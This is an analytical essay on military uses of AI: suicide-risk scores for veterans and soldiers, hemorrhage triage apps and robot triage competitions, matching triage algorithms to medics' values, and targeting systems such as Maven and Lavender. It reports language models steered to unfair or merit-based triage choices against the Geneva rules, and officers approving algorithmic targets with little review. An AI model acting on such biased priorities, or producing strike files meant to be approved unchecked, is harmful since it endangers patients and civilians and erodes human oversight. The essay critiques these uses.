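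The study found no effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) also found none in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, which used 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. Their estimate for the first 12 months was a 25 percent rise in the suicide rate, with an uncertainty range from a 6 percent fall to a 67 percent rise. A large benefit in the first year is therefore unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. They calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference.

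Officials have sometimes claimed more than the published evaluations support. David Shulkin, who launched the program and later ran the VA, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving veterans' lives. The evaluations support claims only about suicide attempts and care. According to FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026), the VA's latest annual report shows that suicide rates fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among the others. The program can explain little of that trend, because flagged patients account for only 2 or 3 percent of suicides in VA care, and saving every one of them would barely change the total.

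Nassif and colleagues blame the disappointing results partly on REACH VET's leaving local staff to choose what help flagged patients get. Their Army program, SAFEGUARD, pairs each model with a particular treatment. Soldiers flagged at their annual health assessment get group training in coping skills, and those flagged after a psychiatric hospital stay get six months of support from a licensed professional. The Army is testing both treatments in trials planned for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, with suicidal behavior as the main outcome. As SAFEGUARD's designers, Nassif and colleagues have an obvious interest in the comparison with REACH VET. They also concede that the soldiers at greatest risk may not be the ones whom the treatment helps most, which a trial can determine but a risk score cannot.

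### What a score can justify

Under the threshold rule, the harm of failing to act is only the harm that acting would prevent. A phone call prevents only some of the harm, but it is also a small burden. Harris and colleagues found that 5.2 percent of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days. If a call prevented one in 20 of these attempts and deaths, calling 10,000 flagged patients would reach 520 people who were about to attempt suicide or die by it, and would prevent 26 attempts or deaths. Most people would think that worth 10,000 calls, even if a few hundred of them were unwelcome.

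Counting only deaths, the same assumption implies that it would take about 37,000 calls, or six months of flags, to save one life. That may still be worth the money, although an effect that small would be hard to detect in an evaluation. The main concern is the coordinators' time. Some told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond. If coordinators would save more lives by spending the same hours on patients just out of the hospital, the VA should have them do that.

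Discharging soldiers fails the same test badly. Of 1,000 soldiers in the Army model's top group, about 13 would die by suicide during follow-up and 987 would not. Discharging all of them would end the careers of the 987, and it might not help the 13. Government Executive cites a study in which the suicide rate in the first year after leaving the military was about 2.5 times the active-duty rate. People who leave differ from people who stay, so leaving may not be the cause. Even so, a commander who discharged soldiers for their own safety might be putting them in greater danger, and a more accurate model would not make discharge any safer for the soldiers it correctly identified.

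Taking away a security clearance over a risk score has a similar flaw. The score estimates the chance of suicide, not whether someone can keep secrets, and losing a clearance can end a career just as a discharge does.

Weapons are a harder case, because keeping a gun out of reach during a crisis can save a life, and a commander can return the weapon a week later. But the Army model predicts risk over a year and does not show whether a soldier is in crisis now. A commander who acted on the score alone would disarm about 75 soldiers for each one who would have died, and everyone in their units would notice that they had no rifle. A clinician can instead use the score as a reason to talk to the soldier and offer safe storage. If the soldier then describes a plan to die, that gives the clinician far better grounds for taking the weapon than any score would.

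Kessler and colleagues wrote that the concentration of risk might justify extra care after a hospital stay, depending on the care's costs, effectiveness and possible adverse effects. They did not propose anything that a soldier would experience as a penalty.

### Risk factors for women

The first REACH VET model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but not to any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, reported this in The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). About one in three women tell their VA provider that they experienced sexual trauma in the military, compared with one in 50 men. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24 percent between 2020 and 2021, about four times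 the rise among men.

Miller replied that the VA had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but dropped it because it was not among the strongest predictors. In Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), an official said that the model favored those at highest risk, and that being male did raise the score.

The reply is accurate but incomplete. Male veterans do die by suicide at a higher rate, but a developer who picks 61 variables for their effect on overall accuracy will tend to drop one that predicts suicide mainly among women, because women account for few of the deaths. Even without a variable, though, the model may still identify the people it describes. The model had no data on trouble with the law either, yet Harris and colleagues found that veterans with such trouble were 0.8 percent of patients and 11.8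 percent of those flagged, presumably because their other records gave them high scores. To settle the dispute, the VA would have to publish how well the model ranked women's risk relative to other women. It declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

The VA began using a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on data from more than 7 million veterans, that finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. "Equitably" has several possible meanings, which conflict when base rates differ, as they do here between men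 and women. All the studies of deaths and attempts concern the first model, so it is still unknown whether the new one helps patients more.

### Who may see the score

The evidence from REACH VET may not apply to people still in uniform. They have more to lose from being flagged as at risk, because their commanders, unlike a veteran's VA doctor, have a say in their careers.

The Pentagon has already had to limit what clinicians tell commanders about ordinary mental health care. An earlier Department of Defense policy, *Directive-Type Memorandum 09-006*, responded to a task force's finding that clinicians were notifying commanders too readily. The notifications led service members to avoid treatment and carry on in operational roles with their problems untreated, so commanders ended up knowing less even though they were entitled to know more. Under the current rule, in force since September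 2023, clinicians do not tell a commander about a member's mental health care unless one of nine exceptions applies. The first exception listed in Semper Admin Portal's *Incident Playbooks*, a guide for commanders, is a serious risk of self-harm.

If a high score alone counted as a risk that clinicians must report, they would have to report every soldier in the top group, about 99 percent of whom would not die by suicide in the following months. Soldiers would soon learn this. Although they can refuse to see a counselor, they cannot refuse to be scored, so they could keep their scores low only by keeping problems out of their records. The model would then lose the diagnoses and clinic visits it depends on and become less accurate for the soldiers it is meant to identify.

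Suicide-risk scores should stay with clinicians. There is a case for sharing them with commanders, who see soldiers every day, can lighten their duties, and will have to answer to the family if someone dies. But commanders also rate officers and recommend soldiers for promotion, and they cannot forget a score while doing so. They need to know what to do, such as keeping a soldier off the range for a week, and a clinician who has examined the soldier can tell them that without disclosing the score.

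Securing the database is not enough to keep the risk scores confidential. SAFEGUARD presents its group course as training in "mental toughness" and plays down suicide, which may spare soldiers some embarrassment. But if only flagged soldiers are invited, any sergeant who sees the class list can tell who was flagged. The Army could prevent this by also admitting volunteers and a random selection of other soldiers, though some places would then go to people at lower risk. It should also tell flagged soldiers why it invited them, since a soldier who learns the reason from someone else is unlikely to trust the next offer of help.

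## Deciding which of the wounded to treat first

A large attack or accident may leave more wounded than the medics can treat at once. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* describes triage as the quick assessment of patients to determine who needs care first. A medic moves from one casualty to the next, stops the bleeding that would kill within minutes, and leaves the rest for later. Medics and surgeons then sort the same people again for evacuation, and once more if blood or operating tables run short. Like a promotion board with a fixed number of places, they can choose one person only by passing over another, who in this case may die.

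An AI system might help predict whether a soldier is bleeding internally, or help judge whether that soldier should be treated before another when experienced medics disagree. A surgeon will eventually find out whether the prediction was right, but surgery can't settle who should have been treated first, so a system that predicts well may deserve no trust at all on the order of treatment.

### Who is bleeding

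Bleeding is the leading cause of preventable death on the battlefield. More than 90 percent of service members who bleed to death do so before they reach a medical facility, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Decision Support System Aims to Improve Battlefield Triage*. A tool that finds hidden bleeding therefore has to work when a medic uses it in the field.

The US Army developed an Android app for this purpose, APPRAISE-HRI, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in April 2024. It was the first triage system the FDA had cleared for assessing trauma patients' risk of hemorrhage, according to the Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*. A monitor measures the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and sends them to the phone. The app combines them in a linear regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, and sorts the result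 into low, average or high risk. It updates the rating every minute.

Innolitics' *APPRAISE-HRI*, a copy of the FDA clearance summary, reports how the app performed on data from 5,895 adult trauma patients. The researchers gave the app vital signs recorded on the way to hospital or in an emergency department, then compared its first rating of each patient with hospital records of injuries and transfusions.

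| First rating | Bleeding | Not bleeding | Share bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 1,347 | 1.8% |
| Average | 257 | 3,631 | 6.6% |
| High | 261 | 374 | 41% |
| All patients | 543 | 5,352 | 9.2% |

A high rating raised the chance that a patient was bleeding from about 9 percent to 41 percent, which is a good reason to look at that patient at once. But a medic who checked only the patients rated high would miss 282 of the 543 bleeding patients, or 52 percent, including 25 who were rated low. This is consistent with the app's clearance, under which it is not intended to diagnose or to direct treatment.

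The ratings may mean something different in war. The patients in the test were aged 18 to 90, while most soldiers are young and fit. Fit young adults can keep a nearly normal blood pressure until they have lost a lot of blood. Bullets and fragments cause most battle wounds, but the app was less consistent at identifying bleeding in patients with penetrating wounds, partly because the test included few of them.

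Bleeding could also be much more common after a blast than it was in the test. In the test, a high rating multiplied the odds of bleeding by 6.9, an average rating by 0.7 and a low rating by 0.18. If 30 percent of blast casualties were bleeding and the same ratios held, a high rating would mean a 75 percent chance of bleeding, an average rating 23 percent and a low rating 7 percent. A casualty rated low would then be about as likely to be bleeding as a patient rated average in the test, but the medic would not be able to see this on the screen.

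A patient's risk rating can also change. The U.S. Army's *VITAL SIGNS* describes an earlier analysis in which the risk level stayed the same in more than 70 percent of comparisons over time. Some of the changes were probably noise and some were patients getting worse, and a medic would have to examine the patient again to find out which.

The FDA test measured the app alone. Army medics who tried it found it easy to use and read its output correctly, but nobody compared how many bleeding patients medics found with and without the app. There is also no fair comparison with current practice. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, a 2026 review, reports that the usual guidelines for ambulance crews miss 10 to 35 percent of severely injured patients. That range isn't comparable with the app's 52 percent miss rate, because the guidelines are meant to identify any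 severe injury and use visible wounds and the cause of the accident as well as vital signs.

### Robots among the casualties

To use APPRAISE-HRI, someone has to reach the patient and attach a monitor. The DARPA Triage Challenge, a prize competition with events in 2024, 2025 and 2026, tested whether drones and ground robots could find and assess casualties from a distance. In the first event, 11 teams attempted three courses each. According to the scores in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, 13 of the 33 runs scored no points.

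*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for the system that took fourth place in 2024. The team's robots had up to 30 minutes on each course to assess volunteers and medical mannequins without touching them. Separate programs looked for bleeding, wounds, breathing trouble and signs of alertness. On their own, these programs attempted only 55 of 180 possible assessments and got 25 right.

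The team then added a Bayesian network, a model that uses what the robot can see to estimate the probability of something it can't. Three emergency medicine experts supplied the rules, for example that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding. With the network, the system attempted 171 of the 180 assessments and got 96 right, or 53 percent of all 180. It was right about breathing trouble in 16 of 19 attempts, alertness in 23 of 57, and severe bleeding in 12 of 19. But severe bleeding was a yes-or-no question, and tossing a coin would get at least 12 of 19 right about 18 percent of the time.

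These results cover 20 casualties on two of the three courses. A hardware failure spoiled the results from the third, and a commander should count that against the system. The scoring also favored guessing, because a wrong answer and a missing answer both earned zero. But a medic who gets no report from the robot about a casualty knows to go and look, whereas a false report of no severe bleeding may send the medic to someone else.

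DARPA made the second event harder, staging a plane crash and a night ambush with smoke and darkness. The event included the first exercise in which medics and robots worked together (DARPA, 2025). DARPA also changed the points scale, so the scores from the two events cannot be compared to measure how much the robots improved.

By the finals of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026, teams lost points for false reports. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes separate tests for finding casualties, sorting them within five minutes, identifying their injuries and measuring their vital signs. Teams that passed went on to an exercise with medics. In the scenario, a tornado had struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some in cars, basements and collapsed buildings (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot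 Spot*). RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots, won the grand prize of $1.5 million.

DARPA awarded that prize for the most lives saved, but under its scoring plan, medics' timely treatment of severely injured casualties counted for only 20 percent of the points. Half the points depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and classified people, and teams could earn a bonus for running the machines autonomously most of the time. DARPA's list of winners includes no error rates. Before buying such a system, a commander would want to know how many severely injured people it missed and how well the same medics would have done on the same course without it.

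In a parallel competition in 2025, teams used hospital data to predict which trauma patients would receive life-saving interventions such as a tourniquet, a transfusion or a chest tube, according to DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data*. DARPA deliberately corrupted some of the sensor data. The winning team scored 25.87 with extensive health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, which is encouraging because medics rarely have a casualty's records.

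However, the programs learned what hospital doctors did, which was not always what the patient needed, and those doctors usually had enough blood and staff. The 2026 finals addressed part of this problem with a task, described in DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, in which the programs had to adjust their recommendations to the resources available.

### Matching a machine to a medic

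Allocating scarce resources requires value judgments, even when the program doing it looks purely technical. Jin, Frock and colleagues (2024), in *AI algorithm for personalized resource allocation and treatment of hemorrhage casualties*, used ten minutes of vital signs to predict how bleeding patients would do an hour later under different allocations of fluid. Their software then picked the best allocation. The casualties were simulated, so the accuracy of the predictions on real patients is unknown. Even if the predictions were perfect, someone would still have to define "best", because the allocation that saves the most people may abandon the person in the worst condition.

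DARPA's In the Moment program starts from the fact that good medics make different choices about whom to treat first. Its researchers measure the attributes that guide a person's choices, set an algorithm to match, and ask whether people would delegate to it. Turek (2024), who managed the program, defines trust here as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. In Lee and See's terms, that willingness is closer to an intention to rely on the algorithm than to trust, and it does not show whether relying on it would be wise.

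To measure an attribute, researchers give people short scenarios in which each answer reveals a preference. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 of them, covering six attributes:

- following protocol even when an exception seems sensible
- treating people alike whatever their identity or past actions (fairness)
- avoiding uncertain outcomes
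- staying with current patients
- favoring patients with more moral merit (moral desert)
- saving the most people

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labeled each answer as high or low on an attribute.

Hu and colleagues then steered language models without retraining them, by adding a description of the attribute, at a high or low level, to the model's instructions. They also asked each question five times under the wanted description and five times under its opposite. An answer gained a vote each time the model chose it under the wanted description and lost a vote each time the model chose it under the opposite. For example, if the wanted attribute was high fairness and the model chose one casualty four times under the high description and once under the low one, that casualty would finish with three votes.

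Without steering, the model Llama 2 13B matched the high answers 49 percent of the time and the low answers 51 percent. A model whose answers don't depend on the target will average about 50 percent across the two, so 50 percent is the baseline. With both steps, Llama 2 matched 83 percent of the high answers and 86 percent of the low ones. Falcon 7B stayed below 50 percent on both. All the models dated from 2023, and current ones would probably follow such instructions better. Still, only three of the scenarios tested protocol and six tested fairness, and the targets were written descriptions rather than real medics.

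The high score for low targets is also worrying, because it means that a model can follow an instruction to be unfair as readily as one to be fair. *DecisionFlow* (2025) includes instructions for both high and low fairness in military triage. *ALIGN* (2025) shows a system set to a high level of moral desert choosing between a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The system treats the thief second and gives the other person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

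### Would medics delegate to it?

DARPA planned from the start to show triage professionals decisions from a matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human, without telling them which was which, and to ask whom they would delegate to (DARPA, 2022).

The program has since reported results from military medical personnel in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes: how much a person tends to favor patients less to blame for the situation, favor members of their own unit, protect their own safety, and search for more casualties instead of staying with current ones.

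Each participant then judged decisions by algorithms that were closely matched to them, poorly matched or not matched to anyone. Participants trusted an algorithm more when its choices resembled their own, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 for algorithms matched on one attribute and 0.23 for those matched on several, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched algorithm and the unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

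The 85 percent figure shows which algorithm medics prefer, but it is little evidence of whether they would hand over the decision at all. It comes from 256 choices by 64 people, and each choice was between two machines, so even someone who would never let a machine pick the next patient had to choose one. This limitation matters because the program's goals have grown. Its second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human supervising the individual decision, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the program's developers.

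McVay and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire reflected behavior. In a virtual-reality emergency, the attribute scores predicted whom participants treated first, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. This is useful evidence that medics act roughly as they answer, but it does not show that they would delegate as they say, and the participants were not under real fire. An exhausted medic with 20 casualties might delegate far more decisions than she had said she would, or switch the system off after its first mistake.

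### Why similarity is not enough

The case for matching an AI system to a trusted person's judgment is strongest when there is no single correct medical answer. If a unit trusts its senior surgeon but she cannot be at every aid station, a system that chooses as she would is better than one whose priorities nobody knows. Commanders already want subordinates who share their priorities, partly because they can predict what those subordinates will do.

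But a commander trusts the surgeon for her knowledge as well as her priorities. A system could share all four of her attributes and still fail to detect a patient's collapsed lung. DARPA's researchers accept this and treat competence as a separate requirement. Similarity could justify trusting a system only if it had already passed tests like those of APPRAISE-HRI.

Shared bias is harder to deal with. A medic who favors his own unit will tend to trust an algorithm that does the same, and the match will count as a success in the experiment. As described earlier, a second adviser with the same blind spots as the commander made him more confident without correcting any of his mistakes. The same can happen with values, but no later outcome will expose the error.

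The law also limits which preferences a medic may act on. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armed forces to care for wounded soldiers in their hands, including enemies, without discriminating against them by nationality or similar criteria. Article 12 adds that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". A medic may treat a comrade before a prisoner if the comrade's wound is more urgent, but not because he is a comrade.

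| Attribute in the medic study | A high score means | Under the rule on order of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Own unit goes first | Not allowed |
| Merit | The less blameworthy go first | Not allowed |
| Search or stay | The medic leaves patients to look for others | Open to medical judgment |
| Personal safety | The medic avoids danger during triage | Not settled by this rule |

Two of the four attributes therefore describe preferences that a lawful system must not act on. DARPA can reasonably defend measuring them, since a service needs to know how much its medics favor their own unit before it can correct the bias. The program also has advisers on ethics and law, according to DARPA (2023). But measuring a bias does not justify copying it into software. Any system that goes into service should have affiliation and merit fixed at zero, and neither a commander nor an automatic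 match to a medic should be able to raise them.

For the other attributes, it is still unclear why a patient's chances should depend on one medic's style. They already do, because whoever arrives first makes the choice, but software could spread that person's habits to every aid station in a theater and make them policy without anyone's approval. It would be better for the medical service to debate how long a medic should stay with one patient before searching for others, publish the answer, and set the system to follow it. The steering methods of Hu and colleagues would work just as well for a written policy as for a person. Some discretion would have to remain for cases the policy did not foresee, including the question of who answers for a delegated decision.

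### Two casualties, one helicopter

Suppose a helicopter has room for one casualty and the next helicopter will arrive in an hour. The first casualty is a soldier with a tourniquet on a serious leg wound. He has a 95 percent chance of survival if he flies now and 85 percent if he waits. The second is a captured enemy fighter with a fragment wound in the abdomen. If he is bleeding internally, his chance of survival is 80 percent if he flies now and 30 percent if he waits. If he isn't, waiting does him no harm. These chances are invented for the example.

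Waiting costs the soldier 10 percentage points. It costs the prisoner 50 points multiplied by the probability *q* that he is bleeding. To save the most lives, the prisoner should fly first if

50*q* > 10, or *q* > 20 percent.

If APPRAISE-HRI rates the prisoner high, *q* is about 41 percent in a population like the one in the test, and he should go. The medic may doubt that figure because the prisoner's wound is penetrating. But he should go even if the rating is much weaker evidence than it was in the test, because it would only have to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5, rather than 6.9, to keep *q* above 20 percent.

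If the app rates the prisoner average, the decision depends on how common bleeding is among the casualties. In the test population, an average rating meant a 6.6 percent chance of bleeding, and at that risk the soldier should go. After a blast in which 30 percent of the casualties are bleeding, the same rating would mean about a 23 percent chance, and the prisoner should go, though the decision is close. The medic would need to know the base rate to use the rating, and would do well to examine the prisoner's abdomen again before the helicopter lands.

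A system matched to a medic who strongly favors his own unit could send the soldier every time. If the rating were high, about ten more people would die in every 100 such flights, and the choice would break the Convention. Sending the soldier is lawful when the prisoner's rating means 6.6 percent, because the reason is medical. The two decisions look the same from outside, so an investigator could tell them apart only if the system had recorded its estimates and settings.

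Now suppose that both casualties are soldiers from the same unit. Waiting would cut one man's chance of survival from 35 to 10 percent and the other's from 90 to 65. Each would lose 25 points, so the expected number of survivors is the same whoever flies first. Some medics would send the man nearest to death, and others would send the one more likely to reach the hospital alive. Both reasons are medical, and better sensors would not settle the choice between them. If the service had no policy, a machine could reasonably follow a trusted medic's preference, but the medic with the two men could make the same choice in a second.

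## Identifying people and places to attack

A medic who doubts a rating can examine the casualty again, but a commander considering an attack seldom sees the people it would hit, and knows them only from images, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Software now turns much of this material into proposed targets, so a commander's beliefs about who is in a building increasingly depend on how well the software works.

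### From pictures to a target file

The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. More than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the military platform built by Palantir works. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Maven puts these detections on a map with radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Another algorithm ranks the forces that could carry out a strike, and language models summarize documents and look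 for patterns across thousands of detections. Air Force Times reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has warned that errors can build up when one system relies on another's output. Suppose the software identifies a vehicle correctly 95 percent of the time, links it to the right person 90 percent of the time, and has an up-to-date location 95 percent of the time. If these errors are unrelated, all three results are right only about 81 percent of the time.

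Draft justifications for strikes need the most careful reading. A military lawyer who is given a fluent argument for a strike still has to find the argument against it. A commander could help by requiring every file to list any evidence that the target is civilian and any facts that nobody has checked.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. But this comparison measures output, and one staff can match another's output while checking each target less. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, on the Army's goal for units to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions. The Army sets that goal per hour. If 20 people shared the work and only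 one of them looked at each target, they would have 72 seconds for each.

Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, found that people were already doing less. In an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she said people used to act at six points in the decision cycle. Maven was replacing them with computers at three of these points and making the person a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), Kraus's review of Manson's book, reports that one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

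### The legal tests

Under international humanitarian law, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. The United States never ratified the treaty, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

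The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a weapon and a time that limit harm to civilians. Even a strike on a lawful target must pass the proportionality test, which forbids excessive harm to civilians.

| Legal test | What a model can help estimate | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What an object is, or who was using a phone | Whether the person or object is a lawful target |
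| Doubt | How likely the identification is to be wrong | Whether too much doubt remains to attack |
| Precautions | Whether sources agree, and who is nearby | Whether waiting, checking again or using a smaller weapon is feasible |
| Proportionality | How many civilians each option may kill | Whether that harm would be excessive |

Software that detects rifles perfectly may still not show who is a fighter. Suppose 1,000 men in a district carry rifles, and 50 of them are fighters while the others are herders, guards and police. If a detector marked all 1,000 men and no one else, only 5 percent of the men it marked would be fighters. The ICRC lists police officers who legitimately carry weapons among the people whom biased software could put at greater risk.

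The ICRC also considers it unlikely that a commander could meet the legal duty by relying on a single system's output. But the duty also requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, which gives them a reason to use good software. A commander who had a proven tool for spotting civilians and didn't use it would have to justify that decision.

The presumption of civilian status matters most when information is missing. A database may list no civilians in a building only because nobody has looked. The attacker has to find out, as far as is feasible, whether civilians are there, and can't treat the lack of a record as evidence that there are none.

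### How accurate Maven has been

Maven's team took its first algorithms to Somalia in December 2017. The labels flickered on and off because the software processed each frame of video separately, and special operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later resumed using it with help from a contractor, and during one live raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Manson also reports that accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30 percent and at times below 10 percent.

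The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as similarly sensitive to weather, light and terrain.

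These figures are out of date. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises, and image recognition in general has advanced a great deal. But officials have mostly given figures for speed. Defense One (2025) reports that the delay before the software detects an object had fallen by 80 percent, while NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" without giving a number. The 60 percent figure is probably too low for today's system, but commanders cannot judge how far to trust it without a current accuracy figure.

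It is also unclear what the 60 percent measured. A supplier could describe a program as 60 percent accurate if it found 60 of 100 tanks and labeled nothing else, or if it labeled 100 objects as tanks and was right about 60. The first program would miss 40 tanks but never label something else as a tank, while the second would label 40 other objects, such as tractors, as tanks and leave someone to catch the mistakes.

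Military leaders need a targeting system's measured error rate because the confidence it reports can be wrong. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. The general who described the test attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

Comparing Maven with analysts can also undervalue it, because analysts cannot look at every image. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Analysts identify nothing in images they never see, so for those images Maven's 60 percent should be compared with zero.

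Finding more objects helps only if someone then works out what they are. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, during the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

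If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that had been missed, but the attackers were then wrong about who was inside. A better detector would have found the same vehicle, so it would not have prevented that mistake.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Two Israeli systems used in the Gaza war raise similar problems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to the first reports, rates people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or another armed group.

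In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army's AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. He reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to Abraham, the army authorized this after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 percent were wrong.

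The army denied this, saying it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and commanders assessed the expected harm to civilians case by case. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of targets being approved in seconds were likely incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

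Outsiders can't determine how long officers spent reviewing each name, but they can calculate how much time longer reviews would have taken. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, they take about 12,300 hours, which 100 people working 12-hour days could finish in under two weeks. If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each name, the army chose to keep the reviews that short.

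The later account shifts importance from the software to the commanders. If they set the threshold, they decided how many mistakes to accept, and even an officer who spent ten minutes on a file would have approved weak cases under a weak standard. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Making Lavender more accurate would not have lowered that limit. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* likewise says that AI was not the only cause of the faster killing. It quotes Abraham's view that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign.

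### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

Even if Abraham's figure is right, its meaning depends on how the army measured it. If staff sampled people whom Lavender had marked, as he reported, 90 percent is the positive predictive value, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. About 3,700 of the 37,000 would then have been marked wrongly.

A supplier could use the same words for a system that, like the test in the first example, catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. If 30,000 of 500,000 men were fighters, a base rate of 6 percent, only about 36 percent of the men the system flagged would be fighters.

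An average can also hide lower accuracy among people whose scores are just above the threshold. Suppose 97 percent of the 20,000 people with the highest scores were fighters. If the average across all 37,000 was 90 percent, then only about 82 percent of the other 17,000 were fighters. When a commander lowers the threshold to get more targets, the added names are the least certain ones on the list. It therefore makes sense to ask how accurate the system is for people with scores similar to that of the person being considered.

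The analysts who checked the sample could have repeated Lavender's mistakes if they relied on the same phone records. Belonging to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas governed Gaza and employed clerks and police officers. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had sometimes flagged police and civil defense workers by mistake. The size of the sample matters less, since with 300 names, chance would normally move a result of 90 percent by only three or four points either way.

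### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept published with the casualty monitor Airwars in November 2026, also looked for an effect of AI across a whole campaign. It compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, gives the main figures.

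| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Airwars gathers and grades reports of each strike. It rates a claim of civilian harm "fair" if it finds at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby, according to The Intercept (2020). In early 2020, it counted 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007 in cases that it rated fair or that the US command for Africa had confirmed. The command acknowledged two deaths. Airwars' new minimum for just four of those years is 104, so later evidence or different rules for including cases must have changed its count, but its figures are still far more useful than the command's.

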